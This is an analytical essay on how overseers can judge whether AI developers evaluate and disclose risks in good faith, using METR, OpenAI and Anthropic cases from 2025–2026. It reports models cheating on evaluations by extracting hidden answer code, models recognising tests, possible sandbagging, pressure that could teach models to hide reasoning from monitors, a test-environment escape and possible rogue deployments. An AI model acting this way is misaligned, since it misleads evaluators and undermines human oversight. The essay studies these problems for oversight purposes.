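### Why a developer might want a low score

Most safety frameworks attach consequences to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, rates all three GPT-5.6 models "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and describes the safeguards the company built as a result. Safeguards take time to build and block some legitimate customers, and a high enough score can also delay a release. Developers therefore have an incentive to get low scores on these evaluations, whereas a high score on a product benchmark helps sell the model.

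These incentives can lower scores on safety evaluations even if nobody plans it. Engineers tend to assume that something has broken when a model does badly on a benchmark the company intends to advertise, and they keep working until they have fixed it. They have less reason to look for a fault when the model does badly on a test of bioweapons knowledge, because a low score is good news and they have a launch to prepare.

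The effort a team puts into an evaluation can easily decide its outcome. Suppose that a model's scores are spread evenly between 30 and 60 depending on how it is set up, and that the developer's framework calls for extra safeguards above 50. A team that tries one setup has a one-in-three chance of getting a score above 50, while a team that tries ten and keeps the best score has about a 98% chance.

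This makes it hard to distinguish weak elicitation from developer sandbagging. It seems fair to distinguish them by why testing stopped. If a manager considered a second round of testing and refused to pay for it because the score might go up, that is sandbagging, even though nobody tampered with anything. If the manager never thought of a second round, the test was only weak. An overseer will rarely find out which happened.

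The EU Code requires developers to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as likely misusers could. A developer whose tests are too weak therefore falls short of the Code whether it weakened them by carelessness or on purpose, and the AI Office can ask for a better test without accusing the developer of bad faith.

The standard for eliciting enough of a model's capabilities is clearer for some risks than for others. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) think a developer could perhaps show that it had met this standard for misuse, because testers can use versions without safety training and train them further, while the public gets only monitored access. When the worry is that a model might cause harm on its own, there is no human attacker to compare with, and testers would need to get close to the model's true limit. Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone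 could currently justify claiming to have done that.

### What an overseer can check

An overseer can learn much about whether a test was serious without knowing what anyone intended. The most useful check is probably to compare the effort a developer puts into safety tests with the effort it puts into the benchmarks it advertises. GPT-5 is a favourable example. OpenAI ran its severe-risk evaluations with the longest answers it had trained the model to produce, beyond the highest setting then available to customers. The 74.9% it advertised on a coding benchmark came from the default setting. Longer answers don't always score higher, but a developer that wanted low scores on its safety tests would be very unlikely to reserve the longest setting for them. Overseers can make similar comparisons of staff time, computing power and the number of attempts per task.

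It also matters which version of the model the evaluator tested, and this can easily go wrong. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model released in November 2025, it received an early version on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second version was final. The next day OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR did so and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. If the bug had lowered the scores, a strategic developer would have been better off keeping quiet about it, so the warning counts modestly in OpenAI's favour, although it left METR with very little time.

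The evaluator should also know whether the version it tested still refused dangerous requests. The developer can tell the evaluator, who can then check the answer against the transcripts.

Thresholds are informative only if the developer fixed them before it saw the results. A company that sets the danger threshold at 60 after learning that its model scored 58 has learned nothing from the test. An overseer can rule this out with a dated copy of the test plan. An overseer that has followed a developer for several years can also check whether its models' scores on dangerous tasks repeatedly land just under the threshold. If they do, and scores on harmless tasks show no such pattern, the testers may be stopping as soon as they have the answer they want.

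Raw records allow an evaluator to find out why a model failed. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When its staff read failed attempts by an earlier version, they found seven faulty tasks, including some with ambiguous instructions. Leaving those tasks out raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. It raised the estimate for GPT-5 by about the same proportion, 28%. The faulty tasks had made both models look weaker, though METR had no motive to do so.

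Finally, an outsider can try to reproduce the result. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in its own software, which gives a model tools and lets it work in steps, and also in Codex, OpenAI's product for the same purpose. METR estimated a time horizon below one hour in Codex, although it couldn't use exactly the same tasks. It suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for somewhat different work, which would be an ordinary reason for the low estimate. Even so, an evaluator that relied on the developer's own tool could have reported less than half of what the model could do.

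However, reproducing an evaluation does not always reveal an understated result. If a developer gave an evaluator a weakened model, the evaluator would reproduce the low score exactly. An evaluation depends partly on facts that only the developer knows about how it trained the model and what it has seen the model do.

### METR's assurance checklist

To address this problem, Barnett and Thiergart proposed requiring developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them, and let outside experts review the justifications. Development would have to stop if the justifications were inadequate. METR began using a voluntary and mostly private version of this idea in 2025, when it evaluated GPT-5. It gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of facts that METR's conclusions depended on and asked the company to affirm them.

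OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 summarises some of the answers. They correspond quite closely to the different reasons for a low score.

| Possible reason for a low score | What OpenAI affirmed about GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Developer sandbagging | Nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities |
| Weak elicitation | It knew of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance |
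| Model sandbagging | Its training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| Some other error | It knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results |

METR could partly check for sandbagging itself. It had an automated monitor examine 789 of its test runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging, though the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August, OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading.

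Signing the checklist tells an overseer little in itself, because a dishonest company would give the same answers as an honest one. The answers become useful if contrary evidence emerges later. Without a checklist, a developer that kept a much better testing tool to itself could say afterwards that nobody had asked about it. Once it has affirmed in writing that it knows of no such tool, a single internal email could prove the statement false.

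Suppose a developer could avoid a delay that would cost it $100 million by hiding the tool, but being exposed as a liar would cost it $1 billion in lost business and stricter regulation. Lying pays only if the chance of exposure is below 10%. An evaluator can't do much about either sum, but it can raise the chance of exposure.

METR tried to use employees' accounts as a check when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR asked Anthropic to let employees see the answers to a checklist. METR then got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to find out whether their accounts matched. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies.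 One interview is weak evidence, but a company that expects several has to worry about what each of its researchers might say.

In one of its answers, Anthropic said that training had put only negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down, which would falsely reassure anyone who monitors its reasoning. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic looked into it and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published information about the problem.

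The first answer fell short of objective good faith, because METR was going to rely on it and Anthropic evidently hadn't checked it carefully enough. What followed is good evidence of subjective good faith, because METR would have had trouble finding the mistake on its own.

OpenAI said that it *knew* of no technique that would *drastically* improve GPT-5's performance. A company could truthfully say this if it hadn't looked for better techniques, or if it knew of one that would improve performance by a third. METR addressed the problem of not looking in one part of the list it gave Anthropic. It asked the company to confirm that nobody had observed the model underperforming on purpose, and also that the company had run monitoring that should have detected such behaviour, so Anthropic couldn't truthfully say yes without having looked for it.

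The statement about techniques had changed by November 2025. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI affirmed that it had shared with METR any technique or tool known to drastically improve performance. The new statement is more useful to an evaluator, which can then try the technique. OpenAI also affirmed that it did not rely on the model for critical safety work. METR wrote that it had not independently verified the statements and had assumed they were true.

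Secrecy weakens the checklist further. METR removed the exact wording of the GPT-5 checklist from its public report, as Sato noted, and it couldn't publish Anthropic's answers. The public can therefore hold OpenAI only to a summary. If an employee leaked a document that contradicted a developer's answers, METR might be the only outsider who could recognise the contradiction, and it might need the developer's permission to say so. California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk might apply to such answers, but nobody has tested this in court.

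METR has since replaced checklists about single models with a questionnaire about the whole company. Its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November describes a plan to assess each company periodically, partly using information requested from the company, and to combine the results into an assessment of the industry. METR first used the questionnaire for its Frontier Risk Report of February to March 2026. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls this approach much more promising, at least for misalignment, than assessing one model at the time of its release.

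A periodic questionnaire can cover models that a company uses only internally, and an evaluator can compare the company's answers over time. If the company states in March that it knows of no better elicitation method, then in June describes one it has used since January, the evaluator can find the contradiction without relying on a leak.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model. OpenAI gave METR the final version and what it called a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual safeguards. METR could read the model's full reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide to its testing software and updated answers to the questionnaire's main points, and told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. A developer trying to understate its model's abilities would probably have refused several of these.

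METR couldn't produce a usable number because the model cheated, and the result depended heavily on how METR scored attempts that succeeded by cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated with the same software.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
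|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

If a model cheats on a task, counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

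The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection would take a person 16 hours or more. Seven months earlier, METR had found 14 cases of cheating in 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Counting them as successes raised the estimate for that model only from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 3 hours 50 minutes, whereas the same choice changed the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold.

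METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. In its system card of 9 July, OpenAI made the stronger claim that the model was below "High", the level beneath Critical. METR's published conclusion doesn't extend that far, so an overseer shouldn't treat it as outside support for OpenAI's claim.

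OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to review and approve METR's post under a standard confidentiality agreement. METR understood informally that they would check for confidential material and not interfere with its conclusions about risk, and it says it changed no conclusion because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to regard the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

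There is no sign that OpenAI abused this right. The published text is fairly unflattering, and OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks" in its own system card, as R&D World noted. But readers can't see the reports that a developer uses such a right to block. If a developer has allowed one awkward report, that is some evidence that it would allow another, though it would have more reason to block a worse finding.

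METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed the cheating and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something more serious, such as a model seeking power. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thought no test before release could settle this, since doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* now proposes to examine developers' internal incidents and ask whether training might be hiding evidence of something worse.

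An overseer judging OpenAI's good faith should assess its openness separately from the quality of the evidence. OpenAI did well on openness, but the evidence was poor for reasons that had little to do with how the company treated METR. The overseer should not hold the missing number against OpenAI or accept the generous access as a substitute for that number.

### A weak argument for a true conclusion

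Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argues that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. This argument relies mainly on the claim that the model was far from being able to do all of Anthropic's AI research.

Under Anthropic's test, a score below 0.6 on a set of research tasks would rule out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the test could no longer rule this out, though the score didn't prove equivalence. The model had also scored close to the maximum on another set of tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting harder to show with concrete tests that the model fell short of an entry-level researcher, and relied largely on a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the surrounding tools.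 Anthropic reported that no participant thought it could.

In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepted the report's conclusion but not its argument. The most reassuring answer staff could choose in the survey was "Unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. If all 16 had put the probability at 40%, which would be alarming, the summary would have read the same.

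The survey also nudged people towards reassuring answers. Its introduction called it a main input for ruling the higher risk level in or out, and the crucial table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people still gave a more worrying answer at first. Anthropic went back to them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard. But checking only the alarming answers corrects errors in one direction. If two people who gave alarming answers and two who gave reassuring ones had all misread the question, Anthropic would have found only the first two mistakes.

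METR's deeper objection was that AI could dramatically speed up research, and create much the same dangers, long before it automated all of the work. Anthropic's argument addressed only full automation. This omission soon mattered, because by August the company's own central estimate of the speedup was just under a factor of two.

Weak arguments alone are poor evidence of bad faith. Sincere developers often write them, particularly when their best tests have stopped working, and a strategic developer has good reason to make its argument look strong. It is more worrying that nearly all the survey's flaws made the model look safer. Even Anthropic's summary made the result sound slightly stronger than it was by leaving out the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the improvements. But most of these flaws could come from the single decision to design the survey to rule something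 out, so an overseer should count them as closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

Anthropic's handling of the evidence, however, suggests good faith. It published the score of 0.613 next to the threshold that the score had crossed. It disclosed in its system card that five people had first answered differently. It gave METR the survey questions and told METR about the miscounted answer. It did not use its power to veto the review or remove sensitive passages. On balance, Anthropic appears to have engaged in motivated reasoning but let an evaluator see how it had reasoned.

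How a developer responds to such criticism is probably better evidence of motive than the original argument. An early version of METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic revised the report, METR's final review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues. For future surveys, METR recommended a bigger sample, neutral wording and an answer meaning "less than 1%". These changes would take almost no effort, so if Anthropic relied on another survey whose lowest answer was "below 50%", inexperience would no longer be a good explanation.

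## Kept promises, open access and other costly conduct

Developers sometimes point to their own conduct as proof of sincerity, such as keeping a promise, letting evaluators in, admitting an embarrassing failure or giving up a commercial advantage. This conduct is convincing only if it would be a greater sacrifice for a strategic developer than for a sincere one, so an overseer has to work out how much the developer actually sacrificed, which is often less than it seems.

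### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect the models' weights from theft and report publicly on what the models could do. The companies faced no penalty for breaking a commitment, and nobody had the job of checking whether they kept them.

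*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) grades all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents gave enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and anything that appeared after 31 December 2024. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 75.6%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

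The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest at 13%. OpenAI beat Anthropic by a single indicator, which means little because the two scorers initially disagreed roughly a quarter of the time.

Scores also varied widely between commitments. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps it advertise them. The average for watermarking was 92%, but many companies met that commitment automatically because they make no audio or image models. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the company scores they describe fit the lower figure.

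These scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish anything, and a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them. A company with a zero may therefore have kept its promise without publishing evidence of it. High scores can mislead too. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation there. The study also can't show whether a company did anything it wouldn't have done without the commitments.

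A high score is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, since a strategic developer with a good communications department could earn one. Some individual indicators are more informative. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements that let a federal testing institute examine their models directly. Such an agreement is better evidence than a web page about a developer's commitment to safety, because the institute could find problems with the models.

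### The missing risk tiers

The promises in a company's own safety framework are more precise, and in California they are legally binding. OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its new legal duties. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI promised to assign every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier comes with safeguards that the company must apply.

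In September the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times by leaving the tiers out of its system cards. None of the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, released in June, the full GPT-5.6, released in July, or GPT-6 Astra, released in September, mentioned a tier. The Midas Project is a critic of OpenAI, but anyone can check this claim by reading the cards.

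OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the new framework explained how its practices fitted specific legal requirements, and had described that framework in much the same way when announcing it.

This reply explains why OpenAI might have thought the tiers redundant, but not why it promised them. It also leaves a gap, because according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. Outsiders most needed a rating in this category, since OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment in July.

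Still, deliberate concealment doesn't fit the facts very well. The tiers were missing from all four categories, including cyber offence, where OpenAI openly gave Astra the worst rating in its older framework. A company hiding bad ratings would probably have hidden that one. It seems more likely that the people who write OpenAI's system cards kept using the framework they knew and nobody made them follow the one written for regulators. That would be symbolic compliance, and possibly a breach of the law, without any plan to deceive.

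An overseer could test this explanation by asking OpenAI for its tier ratings and their dates. If OpenAI rated each model before release, it only failed to publish the results. If it has no such ratings, it never did the assessment it promised, and its confidence about compliance looks careless at best.

The Midas Project had made a similar complaint about another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the watchdog had misread the Preparedness Framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards for a model with high cyber risk only if the model could also operate independently over long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. It explained this reading in the safety report it released with the model.

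An honest company may well notice an ambiguity in its rules only when a real case comes up. But OpenAI had written the rule itself, and it settled the ambiguity just when the stricter reading would have burdened a release. After February it also knew that outsiders were comparing its releases with its frameworks line by line, so its omission of the tiers is harder to excuse as an oversight.

### Access on the developer's terms

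Letting an evaluator in is a costly signal only if the evaluator can publish what it finds.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR unusually good access for its Frontier Risk Report. The report examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read that model's raw reasoning, and gave METR private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

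None of the companies could veto the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made only minor edits in response. But each company could withdraw from the exercise without anyone being told, until it approved the use of its private information. It could also have METR remove or anonymise that information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

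Letting developers leave silently makes staying more informative and absence less informative. Suppose that sincere developers always stay, while strategic ones leave if the findings are bad, which happens half the time. Staying then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of sincerity. If leaving were public, strategic developers might all stay to avoid embarrassment, and staying would reveal nothing. But when exits are silent, readers can't tell why a company is absent. xAI was not among the four participants, and it may have declined, withdrawn or never been invited, so nobody can fairly hold its absence against it.

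In practice, the four companies probably had little to fear from staying. METR was assessing the industry as a whole and tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so a developer with poor results could expect to share any blame with the others. This brings the likelihood ratio back towards 1.

METR acknowledges that it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. This influenced both the offer of a silent exit and METR's decisions about which redactions to dispute. In some cases, METR left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment.

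An evaluator's need for goodwill makes access cheaper for a strategic developer. In the earlier invented example, trust was worth $100 million, and being evaluated cost a strategic developer $170 million, including $150 million from the publication of bad results. If the evaluator's tact or the developer's right to redact halves the chance that a damaging finding appears, the strategic developer's expected cost falls to $95 million. Because that is less than the trust is worth, the strategic developer will also let the evaluator in, and an overseer can no longer tell the two developers apart by their openness.

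The terms have since improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was still written under an agreement that let Anthropic veto it. The reviewers reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that they had changed none of their conclusions, and they expected different terms in future. In October, METR published principles for its work with AI companies. These let METR tell readers about redactions and how much they matter, a right it used in its November assessment.

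| METR's work in 2026 | Developer's power over the text | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, on February and March | Could leave silently, or redact its own private information | Only those redactions METR thought highly relevant |
| Review of Anthropic's August case on misalignment, 20 October | Could veto the review or redact any part | Anthropic did neither |
| Assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up, 5 November | Could redact any private information | Anthropic removed most of the best evidence |

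The November assessment was the most heavily redacted of the three, but readers know this. Under the terms of the Frontier Risk Report, they would have had to rely on METR to decide whether to mention the redactions.

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a large amount of free computing that the companies provide. It does depend on the companies for access, which they can withdraw.

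Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues from this that METR cannot restrain Anthropic at all. METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to step aside, and thinks Anthropic's choice of METR looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

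Gyges is right about METR's authority, and METR seems to agree. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. But the suspicion about Anthropic's motive is hard to reconcile with what happened in 2026, because a company looking for a compliant evaluator would be unlikely to choose one that had recently criticised it. In May, METR published its finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access".

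In September more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, to be open about the terms of their access, and to have no other significant business with the developer. They also want each developer to admit several evaluators and let them say where they disagree. Anthropic meets some of these conditions, and has brought in SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture as well as METR. But METR lacks full editorial control because Anthropic has the right to redact, and Accenture would probably not count as independent because it announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

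Having several evaluators makes them less dependent on the developer's goodwill only if the developer can't quietly drop the strictest one. An overseer should watch whether an evaluator's access changes after an unflattering report. METR's *Updates* records outside tests that found new weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the access each company grants next will be useful evidence.

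### Admitting a gap in safeguards

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its biological safeguards that had left roughly 400,000 contractor chats a day unfiltered for about eleven months. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic revealed a lot in this report that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. He also discusses its admissions that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and let agents work unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

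A strategic developer would have had more reason to admit the filter gap if it was likely to come out anyway. The contractors could in principle have noticed that nothing was being blocked, but those making ordinary requests would have seen no difference. An outsider would have struggled to discover how long the gap lasted or how many chats it covered. So the disclosure seems to have been largely voluntary, and it exposed Anthropic to criticism over the kind of risk it takes most seriously.

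Anthropic would give stronger evidence of good faith by reporting the gap soon after finding it. An overseer would also want to know whether the company searched those chats for dangerous requests. Admitting a fault that has been fixed is less risky for a company than admitting one that remains, because customers and regulators have less reason to act on it.

As Mowshowitz cautioned, Anthropic may still have left out something worse, and nobody can rule that out by reading the report more closely. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the report's misalignment section using only Anthropic's internal version, so they could assess the argument but not look for missing facts.

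A search of the company's records would help much more. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that Anthropic is hiding something worse, and a 60% chance that a search would find it if there is something to find. If the search finds nothing, the chance that Anthropic is hiding something worse falls to about 9%. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, had the power to request an outside review of the report but had not used it.

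Even a sincere report can leave out something serious that the company hasn't found yet, such as the January intrusion that Anthropic discovered only in August.

### A six-week delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a more obvious sacrifice on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue.

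Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that models AI development, gave a median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

This estimate measures how much safer the delay makes the world, not how much Anthropic gave up. A company could give up a great deal for almost no benefit to anyone. But the two are related here, because if Anthropic's progress slips by only a few days, its lead over competitors probably shrinks by only a few days too. The commercial sacrifice may therefore be much smaller than "six weeks" suggests.

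A delay costs a strategic company about as much as a sincere one, which would normally make it a poor signal. But a sincere company places more value on the extra safety work that the delay allows. Suppose the delay costs either company $300 million, and trust is worth $100 million to each. If the sincere company values the safety work at $220 million and the strategic one values it at $50 million, their net costs are $80 million and $250 million. Only the sincere company will go ahead, because only its net cost is less than the value of trust.

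This assumes that Anthropic could have started training sooner. If its computers or data would not have been ready until January, it gave up nothing by waiting, and a strategic company would have announced the delay too. METR's staff inside the company may be able to check this by looking up the start date planned before anyone proposed a delay. In January an overseer can also ask what security and alignment work the company finished during the delay. If it finished very little, the announcement was mostly publicity.

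Amodei announced two other measures that may be harder to imitate. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which costs it sales, though the company itself will judge when the filters are good enough. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

Cotra noted in September that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, after their models misbehaved. Those slowdowns deserve some credit, but less than a slowdown that no incident prompted, because even a strategic developer wants to fix a model whose misbehavior has just embarrassed it.

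### Lobbying in public and in private

A company risks almost nothing by calling for regulation in a speech, but pressing legislators for a rule that would bind it is riskier because they may adopt it. An overseer can therefore learn something by comparing what a company says in public with what it asks for in private.

In a September essay, before his November announcement, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access, and he committed Anthropic to doing so at once. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that under the bill, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would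 also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The draft bill is moderate evidence that Anthropic's private requests were weaker than its public position. Amodei was arguing in public that the danger already justified a slower pace, but his company's bill would not have let the government block a model as a precaution. The company also promised its correction only after the text became public. Still, Anthropic may have thought that a modest bill was the most Congress would pass, and the bill would have added federal rules where there are none. Companies also usually circulate drafts privately. Anthropic's next draft should show whether the state-law clause was really a drafting error.

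OpenAI has a longer record of this kind. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that a new agency should license powerful models. A month later, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had urged European officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose systems as automatically high-risk under the AI Act. OpenAI said that officials had asked for its comments, and its views may have changed before Altman testified. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill stricter than SB 53, arguing that such rules should be federal. Forlini reported that, on the day of the Midas Project story, Altman again called for federal regulation, and for government help in negotiating a treaty with China to slow AI development. A preference for federal rules is respectable, but it doesn't constrain OpenAI while no such rules exist. OpenAI could make that preference credible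 by backing a specific bill that would constrain its own releases.

Anthropic also had reservations about SB 1047. It asked for amendments that narrowed the bill, then said the benefits of the new version probably outweighed the costs. It did this in public letters, so anyone could compare its requests with its reasons.

Meta is arguably the most consistent of the three, because its spending matches its statements. It publicly refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, and two months later it set up a political fund to support state candidates who favoured lighter regulation of AI. This consistency is compatible with good faith, as it was for the nursing-home directors who opposed their inspectors, but it doesn't make Meta's models any safer.

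### Rewriting the safety framework

Developers often have good reasons to revise a safety framework, since tests become outdated and early thresholds can turn out to measure the wrong thing. A revision is more suspicious if it removes a duty that was about to become expensive.

Mowshowitz no longer takes these documents literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects any leading developer to modify the threshold or find another way round it. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, but thinks they should need much better reasons to do so when a decision is pending, and should sometimes make a real sacrifice to honour a rule they now consider silly.

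The best-known revisions have loosened the rules. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in its Preparedness Framework and allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first publicly acknowledge the change and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. In February 2026, TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors went ahead.

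Both companies may believe these arguments, which are not foolish. But any developer can point to its competitors at any time, so an overseer can't infer much when a company does so. The overseer can learn more from whether the company changed its rule before or after it knew that a particular model would break the rule.

When Anthropic postponed training in November, its rules no longer required it to, because it had revised them in February. The delay is therefore better evidence of what its managers wanted that month than obedience to a rule would have been. But it gives an overseer less to rely on, because a company that decides each time whether to pause may decide differently when more money is at stake.

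In its August report, Anthropic reworded several of its risk thresholds. Mowshowitz found the reworded threshold for AI-driven research harder to follow but acceptable. He was more worried about the threshold for novel biological weapons, which now depends only on whether a model can replace scarce human experts, not on other ways it might help.

Five days after METR suggested that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed its early warning threshold, the company stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones, so it did not concede METR's point about the July models. A strategic developer could easily have gone on disputing the evidence for months. But a company can face heavy liability for misleading investors, so Anthropic's lawyers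 may have insisted on the statement.

### Staff who object or leave

Employees are often the only people who could tell an overseer that a developer is hiding something. Letting them speak is therefore much riskier for a developer that has something to hide than for one that doesn't.

In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. Two months later, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that his company had also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and said it would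 not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

OpenAI's agreements were more troubling because people risked losing something they already owned. But both companies backed down only after outsiders raised the subject. A developer that sincerely wanted its overseers to hear from its staff would have done so without prompting.

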